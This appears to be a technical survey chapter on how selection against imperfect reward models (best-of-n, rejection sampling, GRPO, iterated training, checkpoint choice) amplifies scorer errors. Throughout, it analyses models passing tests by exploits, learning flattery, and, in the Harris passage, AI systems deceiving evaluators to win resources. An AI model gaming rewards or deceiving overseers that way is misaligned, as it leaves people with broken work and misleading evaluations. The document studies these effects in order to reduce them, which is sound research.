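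The filter and best-of-$n$ use only the ranking of the scores, so they would do no worse if the exploit scored 10 standard deviations above average. Exponential weighting also depends on the size of the scores, so it is the most vulnerable of the three when the highest scores are wrong.

A KL penalty also cannot separate good answers from exploits that earn the same score. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that, for any one prompt, the best policy under a penalty keeps the starting ratio between the probabilities of equally scored outputs, whatever the value of $\beta$. Suppose a coding model solves a problem properly 9% of the time, passes the tests by an exploit 1% of the time and otherwise fails. Under a weak penalty, nearly all its answers pass, and 10% of those that pass are exploits. A stronger penalty reduces exploits and proper solutions by the same proportion.

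### Too little selection and too much

A low setting often passes over a better answer that the reward model had identified correctly, while a high setting selects answers that the model has overrated. In Wahi's example with two overrated rare outputs, exponential weighting raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, but the reward falls back to 0.40 by $1/\beta = 20$. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found the same pattern in a simplified mathematical model of sampling with a reward, where the error with 50 samples was lowest at an intermediate temperature.

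The downside of a low setting depends on the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty works well only if the reference policy is already good, because the trained policy has to stay close to it. If the reference policy is poor, the developer needs either a better reward or a weaker penalty, which increases exposure to errors in the reward.

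For best-of-$n$, the trade-off depends on how true quality varies with the score. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at score percentile $u$. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the formula for the expected quality of the selected answer:

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, so at large $n$ further gains or losses depend on the small fraction of answers with the highest scores. With 64 candidates, almost half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores.

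Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible shapes for the curve of true quality against the level of optimism. Quality may rise throughout, or it may rise and then fall, which is over-optimisation. It may also fall throughout, in which case the original policy is best, or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking". They prove that the curve has at most one turning point if the measure of true quality is bounded.

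Expected quality under best-of-$n$, $V$, can rise, fall and then rise again as $n$ grows. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. Expected quality rises from 0.40 at $n = 1$ to 0.61 at $n = 3$, falls to 0.05 at $n = 45$, and is back above 0.6 at $n = 1{,}000$. Gui and colleagues proved that $V$ has no more turning points than $Q$, the quality of an answer as a function of its score, so if $Q$ has a single peak, $V$ has at most one.

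The distribution of the errors also determines whether there is a best finite $n$. There is none if the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, selection does no better than a random pick once $n is large enough, so if selection helps at any $n$, some finite $n$ is best. Gui and colleagues also examined the intermediate case of Laplace-distributed errors, whose tails shrink exponentially. In that case, if true quality is bounded, the quality of the selected answers levels off below the maximum as $n$ grows.

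### Tuning the setting with trusted labels

A developer rarely knows how a reward model's errors are distributed, but can measure their effect on a small set of answers. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, chooses the level of optimism using a proxy reward and a trusted score for each answer in the set. The developer needs the trusted scores only once, so they could come from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use.

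HedgeTune first converts the proxy rewards to percentiles. It then looks for the setting at which a slight increase in optimism would leave the average trusted score unchanged. For best-of-$n$, with $r_t(u)$ as the trusted score at percentile $u$, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor $1 + n \ln u$ is negative at lower percentiles and positive at higher ones, so increasing $n$ moves probability from lower-ranked answers to higher-ranked ones. The two sides balance when the answers gaining probability have no higher trusted scores, on average, than those losing it. For soft best-of-$n$, the corresponding condition is that proxy reward and trusted score are no longer positively correlated across the candidates, using the rule's current weights.

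In one of the paper's examples, true quality is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, so it peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the top. On a scale where the best answer has quality 1, expected quality under best-of-$n$ is 0.19 at $n = 1$, 0.68 at $n = 12$ and 0.32 at $n = 80$. HedgeTune finds the setting where expected quality peaks, but its condition also holds at a minimum, so a developer should check quality across the whole range of settings. The search is also less stable for soft best-of-$n$, which has no simple formula for the distribution of the answers it selects.

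Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They altered the proxy to rank the highest-scoring summaries in reverse order and kept it correct elsewhere. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-$n$ with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$, even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries.

A more realistic test used small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold model. In half of the conditions, a quarter of the labels were flipped at random. Over-optimisation was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons, so the best $n$ depends on the amount and quality of the feedback used to train the proxy. Where quality peaked and then fell as $n$ grew, tuned soft best-of-$n$ reached the same peak and then stayed almost level. In some runs quality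 fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all.

A setting may look best on one set of answers partly by luck, which is another case of the optimiser's curse. Gui and colleagues therefore chose a limit on $n$ using half of their data and tested it on the other half. They covered 13 reward models on five tasks, with up to 32 candidates per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as good as average. The six exceptions were all in Python programming. One model's accuracy there peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32, and three others did worse with any selection than with none.

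On those six combinations, the limit on $n$ raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32, but the average gain over all 65 was less than one point. Identifying the few combinations where the limit helps a lot takes trusted labels. The spread of the top scores can be measured without labels, but it predicted these combinations no better than chance. The reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy, which requires labels, predicted them almost as well as the quality of the top eighth did.

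Good test results with 32 candidates do not guarantee good results with more. An exploit that appears in one of every 10,000 answers can lower best-of-32 accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points, a drop that a small test would miss.

The level of optimism can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the upper tail of each prompt's scores and uses it to choose between more optimistic and more pessimistic selection. The method does not require trusted labels, but scores alone cannot show whether the top-scoring answers are good.

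Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, vary the number of candidates according to when a good enough answer appears. An ordinary reward model's scores have no natural zero, so they don't show whether an answer is good enough. Rho and Lee let annotators reject all the answers, and set zero at the value of doing so. Their method generates candidates in small batches and stops once the best one clears a threshold. On a film-review writing task, the number of inadequate answers accepted by ordinary best-of-$n$ more than doubled between $n = 1$ and $n = 32$. With a strict threshold and the option of returning nothing, their method cut such acceptances by 70%. When set instead to stop at the first acceptable answer, it made generation 22% faster on average.

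## Training on selected trajectories and batches

Fine-tuning a policy on its highest-scoring answers changes what it generates, so the next round selects from candidates already shifted towards what the reward model scores highly. Errors in the scores can then accumulate over rounds.

### From selected answers to new weights

Rejection sampling, in which a model trains on the best of its own answers, can begin without a reward model. Patel (2025) explains in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* that people can rank the answers at first, since choosing a good answer is easier than writing one. A reward model trained on their choices can then take over the ranking.

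The fine-tuning step makes each selected answer more probable. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, averaged over the selected answers. If $s$ is the distribution of those answers, the average loss splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim s}[\ln \pi(y \mid x)] = H(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(s)$ doesn't depend on the policy, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence, which reaches zero when the policy equals the selected distribution. The scores determine which answers enter the training set but don't appear in the loss, so once selected, an overrated answer counts as much as a good one. The loss also covers every word of an answer, so if the winning answer contains a correct proof and a needless compliment to the user, training makes both more likely.

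Two papers from 2023 popularised repeated rounds of this training for language models. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then repeated the process with the updated model. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Le Paine and colleagues kept every output whose reward exceeded a threshold. Their method alternates between a "Grow" step, which samples a dataset from the current policy, and several "Improve" steps, which train on that dataset with a rising threshold. Reusing the dataset saves compute but limits how strong the selection can be, because the last Improve step can at most copy the dataset's top fraction. A new Grow step removes that limit by sampling from a policy that selection has already shifted.

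### Weighting a whole batch

A filter gives each answer a weight of 1 or 0. Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, also use negative weights. Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, describe the standard policy gradient as maximum likelihood estimation weighted by advantage, which measures how much better a trajectory did than expected. With $A$ as the advantage, training moves the policy's parameters in the direction

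$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x)$ is the change in parameters that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. Setting $A$ to 1 for selected answers and 0 for the others turns this into filtered fine-tuning.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) calculates advantages from several answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The table compares the weights for four answers.

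| Score | Best-of-4 | Top half | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.17 |

Because of the division, only the relative sizes of the score differences within the group matter. Scores of 0.5007, 0.5005, 0.5003 and 0.5002 would give the same advantages as scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, even if the four answers were equally good and the differences came entirely from the reward model's errors.

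GRPO can also give a rare success a large weight. With a pass-or-fail reward and a pass rate of $p$, the advantage of a pass is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If one answer in 16 passes, its advantage is 3.87, while each failure gets −0.26. This helps when the pass is the policy's first real solution to a hard problem, but an answer that passes the tests without solving the problem gets the same weight.

### Repeated rounds with a fixed reward model

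Suppose each round of training copies the selected distribution exactly. If a share $F$ of the starting policy's answers fall below a given score, the share after one round of best-of-$n$ is $F^n$, since all $n$ candidates must fall below it. The next round raises that share to the power $n$ again. After $k$ rounds it is

$$F^{\,n^k}$$

which is also the result of a single round of best-of-$n^k$. Four rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to best-of-256.

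An exploit that always gets the top score, and that makes up 1% of the starting policy's answers, spreads as follows:

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | Share of exploits | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 3.9% | 0.64 nats |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 14.9% | 1.84 nats |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 47.4% | 3.17 nats |
| 4 | Best-of-256 | 92.4% | 4.55 nats |

If exploits are worth −2, as in the earlier example, true quality improves for two rounds and then falls sharply, even though every round applies the same mild rule. A developer who checked quality after two rounds would have good reason to continue.

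Using several rounds also makes strong selection possible with fewer candidates. Best-of-256 needs 256 candidates for every answer it keeps, while four rounds of best-of-4 apply the same selection with 16 in total. A developer who measures divergence only from the previous round's policy would measure 0.64 nats per round, or about 2.5 nats in total, although the policy has moved 4.55 nats from the starting policy.

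Other selection rules compound differently. Keeping the top quarter of answers for $k$ rounds is equivalent to keeping the top $1/4^k$ once, so the same exploit reaches 4%, 16%, 64% and then 100%. With a KL penalty, $k$ rounds at temperature $\beta$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta/k$ if each round measures the penalty from the latest policy. For normally distributed scores, four such rounds of 0.5 nats each end 8 nats from the original policy. If every round instead measures the penalty from the original policy, the ideal policy is the same after four rounds as after one.

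Real training differs from exact copying. A rare exploit may never appear in a finite sample. If it makes up one in a million answers, a round that generates 40,000 candidates has only about a 4% chance of including it. Developers can also mix in older data. If 80% of each round's training set comes from the original policy and 20% from the latest best-of-4 selection, the share of exploits in the example levels off at about 3.3%. With an even mix, it still climbs to about 46%. Older data also hold back good answers, so mixing is another way to weaken selection and does not separate the reward model's errors from its successes. Retraining the reward model between rounds can target the errors specifically.

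### Which traits spread

The same reasoning applies to any trait of an answer, such as its length, its tone or its use of an exploit. Evolutionary biologists describe the spread of traits with the Price equation, which Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives for a population of organisms and then adapts to AI systems. For training on selected answers, let $z$ be the amount of the trait in an answer and $w$ the answer's weight in the training set, scaled to average 1 over the current policy's answers. The average trait then changes by

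$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \big(\bar z_{\text{trained}} - \bar z_{\text{selected}}\big)$$

In the Price equation, the covariance term is the difference between a trait's rate in the selected answers and its rate in all the candidates. The second term, which biologists attribute to mutation or imperfect transmission, is the difference between the trait's rate in the trained policy's answers and its rate in the answers the policy trained on. Suppose a trait occurs in 1% of candidates, 3.9% of the selected answers and 6% of the trained policy's answers. Selection contributed 2.9 percentage points, and the policy's generalisation from the selected answers contributed 2.1. A developer who can recognise the trait can measure all three rates without a gold reward.

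The equation has no term for true quality. A useless or harmful trait spreads if it occurs more often in high-scoring answers, whether or not it causes the high scores. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, and long answers more often begin with a compliment, compliments will spread even if they have no effect on the score.

The shift in a trait's average under selection also depends on how much the trait varies. If trait and score are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.2, the winner of best-of-4 has on average $0.2 \times 1.03$, or about 0.2 standard deviations more of the trait than a random answer. Four exact rounds raise this to about 0.57 standard deviations. *Value Dynamics* applied the Price equation to selection by a judge and tracked a value that a model expressed over many rounds. The spread of the candidate answers and the correlation between the value and the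 judge's preferences, both measured in the first round, predicted where the value ended up. A version with random noise also reproduced the pace and variability of the changes.

For the exponentially weighted policy that a KL penalty produces, the covariance gives the exact rate of change. As the selection strength $1/\beta$ increases, the average of $z$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(z, r)$$

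where $r$ is the proxy reward and the covariance is over the current policy's answers. If a trait is either present or absent and occurs in a share $p$ of answers, this is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in average score between answers with and without it. With a score difference of 1, the rate is 0.01 when the trait occurs in 1% of answers and 0.25 when it occurs in half. An exploit can therefore stay rare through much of training, then become common quickly, with no change in the reward model or the training method.

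The formula also shows when over-optimisation starts. If the trait is true value, its average rises while true value has a positive covariance with the score under the current policy, and falls once that covariance is negative. Suppose a policy can give useless answers with a value and score of 0, good answers with a value and score of 1, or exploits with a value of −2 and a score of 2. At the start, 1% of its answers are exploits and the rest are split evenly between useless and good answers.

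| $1/\beta$ | Good answers | Exploits | Average score | Average value | Covariance of score and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.5% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 70% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 78% | 12% | 1.01 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 69% | 28% | 1.24 | 0.13 | −0.59 |

The average value peaks near $1/\beta = 1.2$, when exploits make up only about 5% of answers and good answers are still becoming more common. A reward model can thus rank answers well under the starting policy and become harmful later, even if its scores stay the same, because selection has changed the answers it ranks.

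The average score keeps rising. Harris derives the corresponding result for organisms, Fisher's fundamental theorem, in which average fitness can fall only if there is mutation. Imperfect transmission can likewise lower a trained policy's average score, for example when fine-tuning on good answers to one kind of question makes its answers to another kind worse.

Harris writes about AI systems that design their successors while people decide which ones receive computing resources. If a system can deceive its evaluators into giving it more resources than its ability would earn, selection favours both deception and ability. Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on objective tasks rather than by human judgement. Systems could then no longer gain resources by flattering a judge, but they might still exploit flaws in the tasks.

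The Price equation is usually applied to the average of a numerical trait. In *The Price Equation Since Price*, Mann extends it to categories, which would suit a trait such as the style of an answer. *PRICE-RL* uses the equation's two terms in a training algorithm for designing biological sequences. It splits every update into a selection part, which reweights sequences that the policy already produces, and a transmission part, which moves the policy towards new ones. In each round, the algorithm uses the selection part's share of their combined size as a diagnostic for reward hacking. It also steers this share towards a target that depends on how quickly rewards change between neighbouring sequences.

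Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) examines which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, and the researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They want to use measurements to settle arguments about why trait rates change, which are now mostly qualitative. A developer who knew which pressure was spreading a misaligned trait could intervene on that cause.

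Selection acts on what a policy does, so it cannot distinguish between two internal causes of the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts a model's motivations from how much a pattern in its cognition leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and how likely training was to produce that pattern in the first place. A wish to help users and a wish for high scores could lead to identical answers in training. Selection would then favour both equally, and which one the model ended up with would depend on their prior likelihood.

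### Optimism with correct rewards

Favouring the best trajectories can hurt even if every reward is correct. Markowitz and colleagues tested this by ranking the episodes in each batch by total reward and weighting their contributions to the policy gradient according to rank. For an episode at percentile $p$, the weight in the main experiments is proportional to

$$e^{-\eta\, \Phi^{-1}(p)}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile to standard deviations above or below the average of a normal distribution. A positive $\eta$ emphasises bad episodes, which the paper calls pessimistic, and a negative $\eta$ emphasises good ones. At $\eta = 0.5$, an episode at the 10th percentile counts about 3.6 times as much as one at the 90th. At $\eta = -0.5$ the ratio is reversed. Pessimism here refers to outcomes that were actually bad, and the method makes no deduction for uncertainty in the rewards.

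The experiments used two simulated robots on three tasks in Safety Gym, a set of environments with randomly placed goals and obstacles. The rewards came from the environments themselves, with a fixed penalty for each accident. Pessimistic weighting earned more total reward with fewer accidents than optimistic or neutral weighting. With $\eta = 0.5$, it also outperformed two standard methods, PPO and TRPO, on both measures in five of the six environments, and a milder $\eta$ of 0.25 did so in the sixth.

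Markowitz and colleagues attribute part of pessimistic weighting's advantage to exploration. Optimistic weighting concentrates probability on actions that already work, so the policy loses variety quickly and may settle on a poor strategy. Pessimistic weighting mainly moves probability away from failures, which leaves more alternatives open. Exploration can't explain the whole advantage, because one of the competing methods kept more variety and still earned less reward. The researchers think it also matters that pessimistic training keeps shifting to the policy's current weakness, while optimistic training neglects situations in which the policy does badly. They tested only simulated robots with continuous controls and left tasks with discrete actions to future work. Optimism improved coordination in the multi-agent experiments described earlier, so whether optimism or pessimism works better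 depends on the task.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, went further and discarded the best trajectories. They wanted a policy that would work on a real robot whose physical properties differ from those in the simulator. Each training step samples many versions of the simulator, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of the trajectories, which was 10% in the main experiments.

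On a simulated one-legged hopper, policies trained with a single torso mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. A policy trained by EPOpt on masses centred on 6, with a standard deviation of 1.5, stayed upright at every mass tested, with little loss of performance. Some of that improvement must come from training on many masses rather than from discarding good trajectories. In another test, which varied friction, damping and inertia as well as mass, the policy trained on the worst tenth of trajectories coped with a wider range of conditions than a policy trained in the standard way.

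Training on failures works here because the policy gradient weights each trajectory by its advantage, whereas imitating them all would have taught the robot to fall over. Rajeswaran and colleagues estimated the expected return from the bad trajectories alone, so the better ones in that group had positive advantages and the worse ones had negative advantages. Discarding the good trajectories from the beginning, with a small $\epsilon$, made learning unstable, so they first trained on all the trajectories until the policy had found some promising behaviour.

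### Selecting luck

Filtering trajectories by return does not distinguish good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 6 and a gamble that gives 10 with a probability of 30% and otherwise gives nothing, for an average of 3. If the agent tries each action half the time, its average return is 4.5, and 15% of its trajectories are winning gambles. A filter that keeps the top 15% of trajectories will keep only these winning gambles. An agent that imitates them will always gamble, and its average return will fall to 3.

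Every reward in the example is correct. The selected trajectories average 10, but the agent can copy only the decision to gamble, not the luck that followed. In the Price equation, selection raises the average return by 5.5 and transmission lowers it by 7. Strong best-of-$n$ selection has the same problem. Best-of-16 selects a gamble about 93% of the time, so imitating its choices would reduce the average return to about 3.2.

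A policy gradient avoids the error because it also trains on the losing gambles. Over many trajectories, the gamble's average advantage is −1.5 and the safe action's is +1.5, so training makes the agent more likely to choose the safe action.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) studied this problem in *You Can't Count on Luck*, looking at agents that learn to predict which actions preceded a given return and then act as if a high return will follow. In random environments, such an agent copies actions that sometimes preceded a high return, even if they usually ended badly. To correct this, they group trajectories so that the environment's luck does not affect which group a trajectory belongs to, and replace each trajectory's return with its group's average. In the example, all gambles would form one group with an average return of 3, and the safe action would look better. A similar problem arises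 when a language model guesses on multiple-choice questions, because filtering for correct answers keeps lucky guesses along with the faulty reasoning that led to them.

### Pairs with large and small reward gaps

Some evidence from training on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, favours selecting on large differences in score, even when the scores contain errors. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on such pairs by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reinforcement learning stage. A developer with more pairs than training needs can keep those with the largest reward gaps, where the answers are easy to tell apart, or those with the smallest gaps, where they are hard to tell apart.

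In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (ICLR 2026), Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues tried to resolve contradictory findings on this choice. They assumed access to an oracle reward model, so that uncertainty about the true rewards would not affect the comparison, and tested reward model training, DPO and GRPO. Easy pairs consistently outperformed hard ones, particularly with smaller base models, and the advantage persisted when reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on all of them.

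Noise in the scores need not undo the benefit of choosing pairs with large score gaps. Suppose the true values of two answers and the errors in their scores are all independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. The higher-scoring answer is then truly better in 75% of all pairs. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest score gaps, each pair has at least a 90% chance of being in the right order. These gaps are still twice as large as the true differences on average, but this does no harm in standard DPO, which uses only the order of the answers.

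Selecting pairs with large reward gaps can concentrate a reward model's systematic errors. If 1% of answers are exploits that score far above everything else, about 2% of random pairs contain one. All of those pairs fall in the fifth with the largest gaps, where they make up 10% of pairs, and the exploit is labelled the better answer in nearly all of them. Results with noisy estimates therefore don't show whether selecting for large gaps is safe when a reward model has a consistent weakness.

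Other papers disagree about which preference pairs to keep. *Less is More* (2025) selects pairs with large reward margins to make DPO less sensitive to noisy data, and combines several sources of reward to reduce the noise in each. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, prefer pairs with small gaps, with rewards calculated from the policy's own probabilities. According to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), the best choice depends on how the training method uses each pair. Pairs with small margins can destabilise a preference loss, but their preferred answers are still useful for ordinary fine-tuning. The paper's method, MixDPO, starts with easy pairs, using the preference loss, and moves on to harder pairs, using ordinary fine-tuning. It outperformed DPO on three benchmarks graded by language models.

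### Selecting prompts by learning value

*Goldilocks RL* selects prompts by learning value, which need not favour high scores. It predicts the standard deviation of the rewards that a group of attempts will receive. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$, this is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when the policy succeeds half the time. If all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, the GRPO advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. With 16 attempts, this happens 44% of the time on a question the policy solves 5% of the time, and almost never on one it solves half the time.

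Goldilocks was tested with five language models of about 1 to 7 billion parameters on a set of more than 3 million mathematics problems. After the same number of training steps, its accuracy was 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO's. It also reached ordinary GRPO's final accuracy in 28 to 64% fewer steps. Both methods used eight GPUs, but Goldilocks used one of them to run its prompt selector. A rival method that predicts the success rate and aims for a target difficulty did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models.

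Those rewards came from checking final answers. With a learned reward, the spread of scores would also reflect the reward model's errors, so the selector could favour prompts whose answers are equally good but receive inconsistent scores. It could also favour problems that the policy can pass only by an exploit. If the exploit works in half the attempts, the pass-or-fail rewards have the largest possible spread, and the selector would rank the problem among the most useful for training.

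## Choosing among candidate policies and checkpoints

Developers also select whole policies. The candidates may be checkpoints from one training run, models trained with different hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), versions of a prompt, or members of a population that an evolutionary algorithm refines.

A policy's quality is an average over everything users might ask of it, so a developer estimates it by averaging the scores of individual answers over a set of test cases. This averaging removes some kinds of error but not others.

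### What averaging removes

The average score of policy $j$ on $m$ test cases has three parts:

$$\hat V_j = V_j + b_j + \varepsilon_j$$

$V_j$ is the policy's true quality, $b_j$ is the scorer's average error on that policy's outputs, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the random error from the choice of cases and outputs. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1, $\varepsilon_j$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$. The systematic error $b_j$ doesn't depend on $m$.

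If a developer compares 16 equally good checkpoints using a scorer with no systematic error, the highest average score is too high by about 0.18 with 100 test cases per checkpoint, and by about 0.018 with 10,000. If the scorer's systematic error $b_j$ varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest average score is too high by at least 0.18, however many cases the developer adds.

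Training on the scorer makes its errors differ between candidates, because later checkpoints have had longer to exploit it. These differences can change the ranking, whereas an error shared equally by every candidate would not. In the earlier example with useless answers, good answers and exploits, the average score kept rising while true value peaked and then fell. If the four stages were checkpoints, a developer who picked one by the training reward would release the worst of them, even with an unlimited supply of new prompts.

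Reusing the same reward model for evaluation also hides random annotation errors. An annotator may make a mistake at random, but a reward model that has fitted the mistake will repeat it on every test. Scoring more prompts with that model could not expose the error, but a second reward model fitted to new comparisons could.

Training itself follows the same rule, as Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. It estimates the best direction for changing the policy from $K$ trajectories. Independent reward noise that averages zero leaves the estimate correct on average, and the extra variance shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. With a systematic reward error, the expected squared distance from the correct direction is

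$$\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Var}\big[\tilde g^{(1)}\big] + \|\nabla B\|^2$$

Here $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from one trajectory, and $B$ is the total reward error that the policy collects on average. More trajectories reduce only the first term.

Under Timor and colleagues' bound, a labelling budget is better spent on many cheap labels if doubling the price of a label less than halves its noise variance. This applies only to noise. If a cheap judge consistently preferred long answers, that preference would add to $\nabla B$, and buying more of its labels wouldn't help.

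### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which grew out of Reuven Rubinstein's work on rare events in the 1990s, searches for a good policy by repeated selection:

1. Draw the parameters of $N$ policies from a normal distribution.
2. Score each policy.
3. Keep the highest-scoring fraction, known as the elite.
4. Set the distribution's mean and standard deviation to those of the elite, and return to step 1.

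With 100 policies and an elite fraction of 10%, the cross-entropy method fits a new distribution to the best ten policies and samples the next 100 from it. The method is named after step 4, which minimises the cross-entropy between the elite and the new distribution. Fine-tuning on selected answers minimises the same kind of loss, with answers in place of policies.

Suppose each policy has two parameters, skill $a$ and flattery $f$. The scorer gives it $a + f$, but its true value is $a - f^2/4$, so the harm from flattery grows with its square. Both parameters start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the search treats them as independent. The table tracks the policy at the centre of the distribution, assuming a very large population.

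| Round | Score, top 10% kept | True value, top 10% kept | Score, top 50% kept | True value, top 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 4.38 | 0.99 | 2.06 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 0.79 | 2.83 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 6.94 | 0.46 | 3.46 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 7.79 | 0.10 | 3.99 | 1.00 |

The elite fraction determines how optimistic the selection is. Keeping the top tenth brings true value close to its maximum of 1 in two rounds, then overshoots. Keeping the top half takes five rounds to reach the maximum and would overshoot later.

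Noise in the scores does less damage than the scorer's preference for flattery. If the noise is as large as the real differences between the policies' scores, the first round with a 10% elite moves each parameter by 0.88 instead of 1.24. The direction stays the same because the noise is unrelated to either parameter, so its effect on them averages out over a large elite. The elite's scores average 3.51, about half of which is noise, and the new policies drawn in the next round average about 1.75.

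### Searching with logged data

Trying out every candidate can be expensive or risky, for instance when a shop changes what it recommends to customers. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates a policy's performance from records of what an earlier policy, the logging policy, did. The standard estimator, inverse probability weighting, multiplies each recorded reward $r_i$ by how much more likely the new policy $\pi$ was than the logging policy $\pi_0$ to take the recorded action $a_i$ in situation $x_i$:

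$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

If the shop used to pick one of ten products at random and the new policy recommends one definite product to each customer, the two choices match in about a tenth of the records, and each match counts ten times. The estimate is right on average for a policy fixed in advance, but with 1,000 records and a true purchase rate of 50%, its standard error is about 0.07. If 1,000 such policies were equally good and their errors independent, the highest estimate would average about 0.72. The inflation is smaller in practice because the candidates are evaluated on the same records, so their errors are correlated.

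Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, tested how this affects a hyperparameter search. They simulated a problem with ten actions, using 1,000 records for training and another 1,000 for validation. The search ran 1,000 trials with the tree-structured Parzen estimator, a popular adaptive algorithm that concentrates on settings similar to those that have already scored well.

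The estimated performance of the best candidate rose in all three conditions, but its real performance depended on the logging policy. When that policy acted at random, the search found much better ones. When it was moderately good, real performance barely changed. When it was nearly optimal, the search ended with a clearly worse policy, even though the logging policy was its starting candidate and the estimates showed a large improvement.

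Random search, which ignores earlier results, found settings with lower estimated performance than the adaptive algorithm did, but their real performance was about the same in two conditions and better when the logging policy was nearly optimal. Saito and Nomura found that the adaptive algorithm more often sampled settings whose performance was badly overestimated. A search that returns to regions with high estimates also returns to regions where the estimates are too high.

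Their remedy ranks candidates by a statistical lower bound and mixes each one with the logging policy. The share of the logging policy grows if candidates keep losing to it. With a nearly optimal logging policy, the mixing improved final performance by 23.6% and the lower bound by 1.6%. However, mixing slows the search when the logging policy is poor, because it holds back candidates that are much better.

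### When a model fills in the missing outcomes

Inverse probability weighting discards most of the records when there are many possible actions. Researchers often fit a model that predicts the outcome of every action, choose the policy with the best predicted outcomes, and report those predictions as its performance.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* surveyed 55 papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that fitted a model to data and then used it to optimise a decision. Of these, 53 evaluated the decision with a model, and 35 used exactly the same model to optimise and to evaluate. The most common defence, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicted accurately. Only nine papers gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of those intervals accounted for the optimisation.

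The paper then tested the practice on a simulation of refugee resettlement, in which an agency assigns arrivals to 43 locations with limited places to raise employment. Each person's chance of finding work was the average of a personal component and a location component, with no interaction between them, so reassigning people could change who found work but not how many did. The researchers trained models on 33,000 past cases, optimised the placement of 1,000 new arrivals, and repeated the evaluation 250 times.

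When the true gain was zero, the method from an influential 2018 study of refugee matching still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates of the gains from real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. Inverse probability weighting showed no such bias, but its estimates varied too much to support a conclusion. If all 43 locations had been equally likely, only about 23 of the 1,000 people would have gone by chance to the location the new policy recommended.

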